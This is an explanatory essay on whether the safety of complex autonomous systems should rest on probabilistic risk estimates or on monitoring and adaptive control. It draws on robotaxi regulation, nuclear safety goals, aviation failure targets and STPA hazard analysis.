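# Risk Estimation or Adaptive Control: What Should the Safety of Complex Autonomous Systems Rest On?

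## Two ways to argue that a complex system is safe

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does its job without a person constantly controlling or watching it. Someone, usually a regulator or the company that built it, must decide whether the system is safe enough to put into service and then keep deciding whether it may continue running. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about what these decisions should rest on, especially for systems with so many interacting parts that nobody can list all the ways they might fail. The builders of driverless cars, large computing services and advanced AI now face this problem, as nuclear engineers and spacecraft designers did decades ago.

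American regulators both loosened and tightened restrictions on robotaxis in the second half of 2026. In July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration let Zoox, which Amazon owns, charge fares in a vehicle without conventional driving controls (Vimal, *Amazon’s Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis*, 2026). In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from every freeway in the state. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the order came after three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. It then filed a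 software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. The company must now prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they can return to the freeways (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Waymo's overall record makes the order harder to judge. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also reports the company's claim that, over its driverless miles, it has had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The claim and the DMV's complaint can both be true, because an average over all those miles can be excellent even if the cars repeatedly fail in one kind of situation. Freeways are probably a small part of that average, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the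 public only in November 2025.

One way to argue that a complex system is safe is to estimate its risk first. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an analyst lists the accidents that could happen, works out a probability and a consequence for each, and combines them into a total risk. Analysts often do this using fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine and unfold. If the total risk is low enough, the system may run.

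The rival approach is to monitor the system in operation and adapt its behaviour, limits or design when it starts to go wrong. Writers who lean this way, including the engineer Nancy Leveson and the resilience engineering school, doubt that a list of possible accidents drawn up before the system enters service can capture how complex systems fail.

Others would combine the two approaches, and California's rules for autonomous vehicles do something similar. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must prepare a structured safety case, before it applies to deploy commercially. Afterwards it must report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, and the DMV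 may limit the size of its fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which it drives. The announcement does not mention a probability of harm. California combines checks before deployment with monitoring afterwards, which is slightly different from combining risk estimates with monitoring.

### Hazard, risk and the kind of system

A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as an earthquake. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati) follows disaster planners in distinguishing the hazard from exposure (the people and buildings in the zone) and vulnerability (how badly an earthquake would hurt them, given the building standards and evacuation plans). People can't stop an earthquake, but they can reduce their exposure by moving away and their vulnerability by building better. On a freeway, the hazard is a car moving at speed, the exposure is the road crew, and the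 crew's vulnerability depends partly on the barriers around it. When the DMV took Waymo's cars off the freeways, it eliminated the exposure, and it could do so without estimating how likely a collision was.

Risk is what most definitions get by adding probability. The Royal Society in 1983 equated it with the probability of an adverse event within a stated period, and the European Union's AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a PRA the combination is a sum over the scenarios on the analyst's list:

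R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario and c is its consequence. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would injure ten people, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would injure a thousand. Each adds 0.01 expected injuries a year, so they count equally in the sum, although most people would not consider them equal. An accident that nobody has thought of adds nothing, because it has no term in the sum. Engineers call the cause of such an accident an undiscovered failure mode, and much of the debate is about how to deal with it.

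Judge, Elahi and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones in *Beyond the limits of knowledge*. Complicated systems have clear boundaries and stable relations of cause and effect, while the behaviour of complex systems emerges from interactions among their parts and with their surroundings. A mechanical clock is complicated because a patient person can work out what each wheel does. City traffic is complex because drivers respond to one another, and a small change in one street can alter the flow in the next. The paper adds that the distinction is not absolute and that a system can move from one category to the other over time.

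Their account of a power cut in England shows both such a crossing and tight coupling, in which a disturbance in one part of a system spreads quickly to others, with little slack or time to intervene. In August 2019 a lightning strike set off a failure in the electricity transmission system. More than a million users lost power, and the disruption spread to railways, hospitals, water supplies, oil refineries and airports. Two major power stations shut down, and many small generators on the local networks dropped out. The small generators together may have accounted for a larger loss of power than the two stations. They had multiplied over the previous decade, but some operating practices and design codes still dated from a grid with a few large plants. A careful risk estimate that was right for the older grid could have been wrong by 2019. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of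 accidents on the combination of complexity and tight coupling.

Under California's legal definition of autonomy, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles that can perform the driving task without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person, but not those with only driver assistance. Monitoring matters because the driver of an ordinary car notices when something strange is happening ahead. Without a driver, another part of the system has to notice it, whether software in the car or remote staff.

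### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Engineers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatory. For example, you cannot predict which face of a fair die will come up, however much you know about the die. If the die may be loaded, you also have uncertainty from ignorance, which engineers call epistemic. You can reduce it by rolling the die a few hundred times and counting how often each face comes up.

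In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Bosch researchers Gansch and Adee (2023) think that automated driving needs a third category of uncertainty, which they illustrate with an imaginary universe of two planets. An astronomer who has recorded many sightings can estimate the probability of finding a planet in a given region of space, but where it is at a given instant remains a matter of chance. The estimated probabilities are also slightly off because the number of sightings is finite. This error is epistemic, and every new sighting reduces it. Then an unknown third planet makes the two planets move in a way the model does not allow. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, which they define as complete ignorance of something relevant that the model leaves out. They admit that the border with ordinary epistemic uncertainty is blurred, and offer surprise as a rough test.

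By November 2026, Waymo's trouble was a known failure mode that the company's remedy had not fixed. An unfamiliar layout of cones and trucks may once have been an unforeseen hazard, but Waymo had already recalled its fleet over construction zones that summer.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. (Engineers use "risk" differently, for the combination of probability and consequence.) Knight's test is whether one can form a group of similar instances. A champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the maker can treat the loss as a regular business cost. Insurers do the same with fires by pooling many buildings. A nearly unique situation has no such group, so there is no frequency to measure. By this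 test, the failure of a mass-produced valve is a risk, and the first flight of a new spacecraft is largely an uncertainty.

Knight made a concession that defenders of numerical estimates can use. He wrote that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how someone acts when facing a single decision, because people turn their opinion into something like odds and act on it. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to each black one, and another knows only that both colours are present. If the second man has to bet, he must act as though the chances were equal. A regulator who licenses a reactor is in a similar position, so there is a fair case for stating the odds implicit in the decision. The reply is that a fifty-fifty estimate based on ignorance looks the same on paper as one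 based on counting the balls, although only the ignorant man has a reason to pay for a look inside the urn before he bets.

Deep uncertainty is a later and broader idea from policy analysis. Robert Lempert, Warren Walker and their colleagues defined it as a state in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities in it, or which outcomes to consider. The wording varies across sources. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, which cites work by Lempert and others from 2003, refers to the prior probability distribution for uncertain inputs, while RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Knight asked whether there is a frequency to measure. The later definition also covers cases where experts give conflicting probabilities, which is fairly common when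 a technology is new.

Deep uncertainty comes in degrees. Often people can name a bad outcome but have no idea how likely it is. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* describes this as being able to list plausible futures without being able to rank them by likelihood. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose AI model that can write code. Anyone can foresee that somebody will trick it into writing malware, but it is unclear how to assign a probability to that before large-scale deployment. The third planet is a worse case, because nobody had listed it as a possibility. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, methods that depend on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He was writing about public policy, where a plan may run for decades and cannot be tested beforehand,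 so his argument does not carry over unchanged to a car that its makers can first drive on a closed course.

### Feedback, and two meanings of adaptation

Monitoring and adaptation depend on feedback. A feedback loop has four parts: a process to be kept within limits, a sensor that measures it, a controller that compares the measurement with a target and computes a correction, and an actuator that applies the correction. In simple cruise control, the process is the car's motion and the sensor is the speedometer. When the car slows on a hill, the controller computes how much more power the car needs, and the throttle, which is the actuator, opens. The sensor then measures the new speed and the cycle repeats, so the system can respond to the hill without anyone having predicted it.

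The rule inside that controller is fixed: so much throttle for so much lost speed. An adaptive controller, in the engineer's narrow sense, also changes the rule. From the way the car responds it might estimate that there is a heavy trailer behind, and from then on open the throttle further for the same loss of speed. (The "adaptive cruise control" on sale in ordinary cars takes its name from keeping a distance to the vehicle in front, and need not be adaptive in this sense.)

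Gansch and Adee describe a much larger control loop. Their controller is the whole organisation that develops the vehicle, and the process it controls is the vehicle on the road. Prototypes, field reports and studies of the traffic environment serve as the sensor, and the engineers act on the process by building and changing the product. Waymo's recall was one cycle of this loop and took weeks, whereas a cycle of cruise control takes a fraction of a second. The DMV's order came from an even larger loop that includes the company.

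People on both sides of the dispute switch between these meanings. Proof that a self-adjusting controller can become unstable is not an argument against letting a regulator shrink a fleet. A good record of recalls and field reports also does not show that software is safe if it changes its own settings while the vehicle is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. The broad strategy can use adaptive controllers but does not need them, since people can read incident reports and change the rules themselves.

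Both meanings share one difficulty, which is that the controller relies on a model that may be wrong. Gansch and Adee cite a theorem from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A controller must therefore include some prediction of what its corrections will do, and the same ignorance that makes a risk estimate wrong can make those corrections wrong too. However, a control loop keeps receiving evidence. The DMDU Society, an association of researchers on deep uncertainty, notes that such uncertainty often involves decisions over time, in interaction with the system, and a one-off estimate can't take account of what people learn along the way.

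### Before or during, with numbers or without

The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether the safety work happens before or during operation. The second is whether anyone states the uncertainty in numbers, as a probability, an interval or a bound. Engineers call this uncertainty quantification, and PRA is only one use of it. All four combinations of answers exist, so the positions don't fall on a single line from probabilities to monitoring.

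| | With numbers for the uncertainty | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before operation | Probabilistic risk assessment: add up the probability and consequence of each listed accident | Restricted operating domain: design the car for certain roads and weather only |
| During operation | Run-time monitor on perception: slow the car or stop it when the software's estimate of its own uncertainty passes a threshold | Emergency geofence: officials close an area and the company must direct its cars to leave |

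Gansch and Adee recommend restricting the system's domain as one way to prevent uncertainty, and they also list machine-learning components that estimate their own uncertainty. A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the system is leaving its safe conditions. If it is, the system switches to a fallback, which is a slower or simpler behaviour. The geofence comes from the California rules, which give a manufacturer two minutes to direct its fleet out of the area. Officials can use it without estimating how likely a robotaxi is to block a fire engine.

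Waymo's 95 per cent figure belongs in the lower left of the table with the run-time monitor. Although it is a number, it comes from observing cars in service, so no analyst had to imagine an accident to produce it. People who distrust PRA because its list of accidents is incomplete can therefore accept the figure, at least for the roads on which Waymo collected it. But anyone who objects that averages hide recurring faults should distrust it as much as a forecast.

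## The case for estimating risk before operation

The first reactor of a new design has no accident record, so regulators have to judge how likely a serious accident is before the reactor operates, even if they do so only by deciding that the plant is safe enough. Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) want analysts to write down that judgement as a number, along with their reasoning, so that other engineers can check it for mistakes.

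Many PRAs use a definition of risk that two American consultants, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each row holds a scenario, its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is the entire table. Kaplan and Garrick object to reducing the table to a single sum because that hides too much. They would instead draw a risk curve, which plots how often damage of at least a given size occurs. For the two accidents that counted equally in the earlier sum, the curve shows ten or more injuries about once in 1,000 years and a thousand or more once in 100,000 years, so a reader can see that the second accident is rarer but much worse.

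### One accident, worked through

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) is a short defence of the method by George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who later became a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It describes the method as working from the top down. The analyst first chooses the end states to avoid, such as a damaged reactor core or the loss of a crew, and then identifies initiating events, which are disturbances that could lead to an end state if nothing stops them. The analyst connects the two with event trees and fault trees, estimates a probability for each path, and ranks the paths by expected frequency. Older safety analysis usually works from the bottom up, starting with a failed component and tracing what follows. If the result is unacceptable, engineers add a backup or a wider margin without calculating how much it helps.

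Suppose a plant's main cooling pump stops about once in ten years, and either of two backup channels can cool the plant alone. The initiating event is the pump stopping, with a frequency of about 0.1 a year, and the end state is an overheated core.

The event tree starts from the stopped pump and splits at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. This tree splits only once. Either at least one backup channel starts and the plant cools down, or neither starts and the core overheats. A real tree would also split for the shutdown system, the containment building and the operators, and each route through it would be a separate scenario.

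To find the probability that neither channel starts, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Cooling fails only if both channels fail, so the channels meet at an AND gate. A failed sensor, a failed pump or a stuck valve is enough to stop a channel, so these three faults meet at an OR gate. If they occur in 2, 5 and 3 of every 10,000 demands, each channel fails about 10 times in 10,000, or once in 1,000.

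The analyst can now list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that suffice for the accident. There are nine, because any of the three faults in one channel can coincide with any of the three in the other. If the channels fail independently, the accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ a year,

or once in ten million years.

That figure is not credible, because the two channels may not fail independently. They may come from the same factory, a technician may have set both sensors wrongly, or a flood could reach both pumps. When one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In a fault tree, it adds a cut set with only one member.

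A simple way to include it is to assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables the other channel too. With an initiating frequency f and a channel failure probability q, the accident frequency is

F = f × [βq + ((1 − β)q)²].

If β is 5 per cent, shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, while independent double failures contribute about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the total by 0.1 gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year, or one in 200,000 years. This is about fifty times the first answer, although each channel is as reliable as before.

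| Share of channel failures with a common cause | Accidents a year, two channels | Accidents a year, three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three channels. A third channel makes the plant a thousand times safer if all failures are independent, but it reduces the accident frequency by only about 2 per cent if 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a shared cause. The money would be better spent on making the second channel different from the first, by using a pump from another manufacturer and putting it in another room.

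That conclusion is hard to reach without numbers. Apostolakis (2013), in *Importance of Risk-Informed, Performance Based Regulations*, lists reliance on qualitative rules such as the single-failure criterion among the problems of older safety analysis. That criterion requires a safety function to survive the failure of any one component. If it is taken literally, two identical pumps satisfy it whether β is zero or 10 per cent.

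The fifty-fold correction is also only as reliable as the estimate of β, which rests on few events because plants rarely lose both channels at once.

### How sure the analyst is

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability, which people confuse in ordinary speech. A frequency is how often an event would occur if you could run the plant for millions of years. A probability expresses how confident someone is, given what they know. They define its scale using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower while blindfolded. An analyst can then state a probability for each possible value of an unknown frequency.

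This is their reply to people who say rare accidents provide too little data to estimate probabilities. Without enough data, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Knight would have called many of these cases uncertainty rather than risk, but he also thought that people who must act turn their opinions into odds.

The evidence for a frequency comes from general engineering knowledge, experience at similar plants and the plant's own record. Kaplan and Garrick combine these sources using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the probability the analyst first gave each possible frequency by how likely the new evidence would be at that frequency. Suppose experience elsewhere is worth as much as seeing one turbine stoppage in ten years. Under a standard choice of prior distribution, if this plant then runs for ten years without a stoppage, the estimate falls from one stoppage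 in ten years to one in twenty.

The analyst then has to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. The usual method is to draw a value for each input at random from its distribution, calculate the accident frequency, and repeat this thousands of times. In the pump example, suppose the analyst is 90 per cent sure of each input (the pump's stopping rate, the channel's failure probability and β) to within a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent and the distributions lognormal, the middle estimate remains about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, with a 90 per cent range from roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. This range is narrower than a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) either way, because all three inputs are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. The average is about 10⁻⁵, twice the middle estimate, because a few very high results pull it up.

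That range covers errors in the inputs but not a missing branch in the tree. In *My Favorite Complaints*, a set of conference slides, Apostolakis (2003) calls such parameter uncertainties, which analysts had been quantifying since 1975, "not very important in most applications". Kaplan and Garrick, by contrast, argue that two rational people with identical evidence must calculate identical risks, but in practice experts do not. In 1982 the consultancy Science Applications estimated higher probabilities of severe reactor accidents than an official study had, and the nuclear industry's institute replied that the consultancy's figures were 30 times too high.

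### What analysts found by doing it

Apostolakis says analysts estimate risk to understand how a system can fail and which failures matter most. His defence of the practice does not depend on the totals being accurate, and he says experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. He offers three cases.

The first is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), in which a team under the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen applied event trees and fault trees to American light-water reactors. Specialists had assumed that severe core damage was extremely unlikely but would be catastrophic. Rasmussen's team estimated that it would happen once in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), much more often than people had expected, and concluded that the consequences would not always be catastrophic. They also found an important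 route that traditional analysis had missed, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building, and they estimated how much common-cause failures and human error mattered.

The study's reassuring estimates of total risk fared worse. Its summary put a person's yearly chance of dying from an accident at any of 100 nuclear plants at less than one in five billion. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and operators' mistakes, both of which the study had stressed, led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

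The second case is an early probabilistic study of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units, which drove the orbiter's hydraulics. Engineers had already examined the units using failure modes and effects analysis, a traditional method of working out what happens if each part fails. They had identified 313 scenarios and placed 106 of them on a list of critical items. The probabilistic study attributed 99 per cent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the critical list. Apostolakis argues that managers can deal with 20 scenarios far more effectively than with 106.

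The 99 per cent figure comes from the study's own probabilities, so it cannot show that those probabilities were right. If the analysts had badly underestimated the probability of one of the other scenarios, the short list would have diverted attention from it. The two omitted scenarios are better evidence, because engineers could check the hardware to see whether the failures were possible.

The third case is the US Army's incinerator for chemical munitions at Tooele, where analysts estimated the risks while the plant was under construction. They found that the risk to workers came mainly from one scenario, in which vapour from the chemical agent built up in an airlock that fed a furnace, and ignited. The builders added a vent to the airlock, and the operators limited how long anything could stay inside. A careful engineer might have found the same hazard without estimating any probabilities,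 but ranking the scenarios by risk gave a reason to deal with this one first. The numbers only had to be roughly correct for that purpose.

In all three cases people used the analysis to find dangers. Apostolakis calls this the second of three phases an industry goes through. In the first, its safety engineers distrust the method. In the third, they trust it enough to relax older requirements that seem to add cost but little safety. By his account, the American nuclear industry took about a quarter of a century to get from the 1975 study to the third phase, which began with NRC guidance in 1998. Errors are more serious in the third phase, because an analyst who underrates a hazard may remove the protection against it, which is worse than wasting money on a vent for an overrated one. The three cases support using the analysis to find dangers much better than they support using it to relax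 requirements.

He points out to people who see no point in such uncertain numbers that the uncertainty exists with or without the study, and that somebody will make the decision anyway. But he insists that independent experts review the results before anyone uses them.

### What Apostolakis concedes

When Apostolakis wrote, risk analysts could handle routine human errors, such as maintenance mistakes, reasonably well. They did badly with errors of commission, in which a crew responding to an accident does something that makes it worse. They also left out cases where a crew improvises and rescues the situation, which he says happens often.

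Safety culture was another gap. After an accident it is easy to blame a bad culture, but nobody had found indicators that would reveal one beforehand, and Apostolakis doubted that risk assessments would include culture for a very long time, if ever. He left design and manufacturing errors to testing. (He took some comfort from an NRC study of the departures from approved designs that plants reported in 1998, of which only 1 per cent had any safety significance.)

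Software matters most for autonomous systems. Models that treated a program as a black box with a failure rate were available in 2003, but Apostolakis praised his colleagues for not rushing to use them, because the models' assumptions were dubious. A valve sticks in some fraction of demands because it wears or corrodes. A program with a mistake fails every time it receives an input that exposes the mistake, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. Apostolakis therefore relied on extensive testing of software and on using several different programs for the same job. This gap in risk estimation was tolerable in a nuclear plant of 2003, which depended mostly on pumps and pipes, but it is more serious in a driverless car, which is controlled by software.

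He can make these concessions because his proposal is modest. He writes that decisions should be risk-informed, not risk-based, meaning that a calculated risk is one consideration among several and never settles the matter alone. The traditional requirements stay largely in place, including defence in depth, which is the use of several different layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. If an analyst forgets a scenario, one of the layers may still prevent the harm.

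Apostolakis therefore does not hold the view that critics attribute to PRA's defenders, that safety decisions should rest entirely on a number. But his position requires weighing a calculated risk against the traditional requirements, and nobody had a formal method for doing this, so the outcome depended on the judgement of whoever was deciding. He also warns in his slides that when PRA is only one input, analysts become less rigorous, subjectivity increases and the calculation carries less weight.

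### Safety goals and probability targets

For two decades American regulators licensed reactors without calculating the probability of an accident. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, quotes a 1956 letter to Congress in which the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, listed the conditions for safety, the first of which was recognising all possible accidents that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material. Engineers made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and added layers of protection. Nobody calculated the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite those protections.

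After Three Mile Island, the NRC tried to define how safe reactors had to be. In 1980 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed numerical limits that gave extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths. This partly answered the complaint that simply adding up expected deaths counts such an accident the same as a series of small ones. The NRC's 1983 trial policy set a limit on large-scale core melts, whose probability should normally be less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

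The final policy of 1986 omitted that number and instead set objectives for the risk to people living near a plant. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first objective limits the risk to one in two million a year. The commissioners also proposed, for further study by their staff, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

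How analysts summarise their uncertainty can affect whether a plant meets such a number. In 1985 the advisory committee supported the principle that no single accident or issue should use up more than about 10 per cent of any objective. Under the one-in-10,000 objective for core melts, that allows 10⁻⁵ a year for one accident. In the pump example, the middle estimate is half that limit, but the mean is equal to it. The NRC chose means in 1986, but added that it was still necessary to understand the uncertainties behind them.

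Under the policy, the goals are not a substitute for the regulations or a sole basis for licensing decisions, and the NRC later told its staff to add that they are "goals" and not limits. In 1987 the advisory committee thought that nobody could calculate risk precisely, but that the staff would make more consistent decisions if they used the goals and PRA. Kaplan and Garrick would still object to any fixed threshold. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because its acceptability depends on the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

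Aviation's target looks stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the acceptable probability of a failure in a large airliner's systems according to the severity of its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, and 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion hours, for a catastrophic one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The last limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately.

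The target began as a rough calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every ten million flight hours, assuming they caused a tenth of all accidents. Regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a typical large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided one in ten million by 100, which gave a target of one in a billion per flight hour for each condition.

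Common-cause failures make a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour extremely hard to meet. If two redundant channels each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in an hour's flight, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the target. If 5 per cent of their failures share a cause, that probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the target. To meet the target, fewer than about one failure in 10,000 can have a shared cause.

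The FAA therefore does not rely on probability calculations alone, which it says are generally insufficient to show that a failure is improbable enough. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. For highly integrated electronics and software, it has added development assurance, which means checking how engineers write, test and correct the requirements and the design. The FAA excludes some equipment from the probability rules. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can work out how likely each scenario is, so the FAA instead requires particular features or reliability tests for emergency lighting and some escape equipment.

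### The 2026 rule for new reactors

The NRC has given risk analysis a larger role in licensing through a new rule, Part 53. The rule was published on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). The existing routes, Parts 50 and 52, assume water-cooled reactors, so companies with other designs have had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 is open to any type of fission reactor, and developers may still use the old routes.

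Even this rule does not strictly require a PRA. *Analysis requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) calls for a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of them, alongside other accepted engineering methods. Applicants must use the analysis to help choose the events that the plant has to withstand, sort equipment by its importance to safety and judge whether the layers of protection are adequate. For a set of severe reference accidents, known as design-basis accidents, the rule keeps the old approach. The applicant assumes that only equipment classed as safety-related and the human actions covered by the rules are available, and must show conservatively that the radiation dose stays within a fixed limit. For other events, the plant may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or programme, as Morgan Lewis'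 *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains.

The rule also sets no numerical target for those other events. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC. The law firm Perkins Coie expects the first applicants to have to show, largely through their PRAs and with no precedents to follow, that their designs are safe enough. Its *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* also reports that Part 53 drops the separate assessment of an aircraft crash because the NRC decided that the broader risk analyses cover such events well enough. This is Apostolakis's third phase, and the soundness of the decision depends on the quality of those analyses.

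The agency has kept changing its rules since then. In July it proposed another overhaul of reactor licensing, this one 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). On 22 October it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from demonstration reactors that the Departments of Energy or War had authorised (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

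The Licensing Modernization Project, the risk-informed method central to Part 53, predates the rule and is already in use. In November the NRC issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas after its first review of a gas-cooled design under this method (Newsroom America, *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026). The permit allows the company to build the plant, but the company needs a separate licence before it loads fuel.

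The operator of a plant licensed under Part 53 must update the plant's risk analysis at least every five years until the plant closes for good. Each update must account for modifications, new procedures and data on how the plant has actually performed.

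## The case for monitoring and adaptation

The operator of a plant licensed under Part 53 corrects its risk analysis as it gains experience, but the analysis remains the starting point. Three schools of thought start elsewhere. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, wants engineers to design controls that keep a system within safe limits. Resilience engineers, led by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, rely on organisations that can cope with surprises. Planners who work under deep uncertainty decide in advance which measurements to watch and how to respond when those change.

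Leveson belongs with the advocates of monitoring and adaptation because she treats safety as a matter of control and refuses to base it on likelihoods. She differs from them in doing most of her safety work before a system operates.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors in the legs detected the ground. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recounts that the legs produced false landing signals when they unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No data came back from the descent, so investigators could only call this the most probable cause. The sensors and the software both behaved as their designers should have expected, since engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals but nobody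 had put this in the software's requirements.

Such an accident is hard to put into a fault tree, because the analyst needs a fault with a probability at the bottom of each branch, and a missing line in a requirements document has no failure rate.

Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to the habit of dividing a system into parts, analysing each part alone and combining the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. Leveson and Thomas think these assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical machines, but not for systems that rely heavily on software.

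They also give an example of a prediction that went wrong. The manufacturer of the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787 calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, fifty aircraft flying ten hours a day would have one such event in about 55 years. But in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The malfunction also cut the power to valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft. This was a common-cause failure, which an analyst can include in a fault tree only after thinking of it.

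Leveson starts from safety constraints instead. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a deep-water well must not exceed a safe level. Controllers, which can be pilots, computers, companies or regulators, enforce these constraints. Each one acts on a model of what it controls. On this view, an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. A pilot who does not know that ice is forming will not turn on the de-icing system, even if it works.

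Her method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes its four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could lead to them. An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard in a particular situation, or the absence of a command that the situation requires. The table illustrates the four types with examples from *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016), which applied STPA to an upgraded version of the Black Hawk, a US Army helicopter.

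| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the Black Hawk |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | The cockpit display does not show an electrical caution although there is a fault |
| Someone gives the command when it is unsafe | The display shows the caution although there is no fault |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The caution appears too late for the crew to recover |
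| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The flight computers hold a rotor command for too long, which leaves the rotor at the wrong speed |

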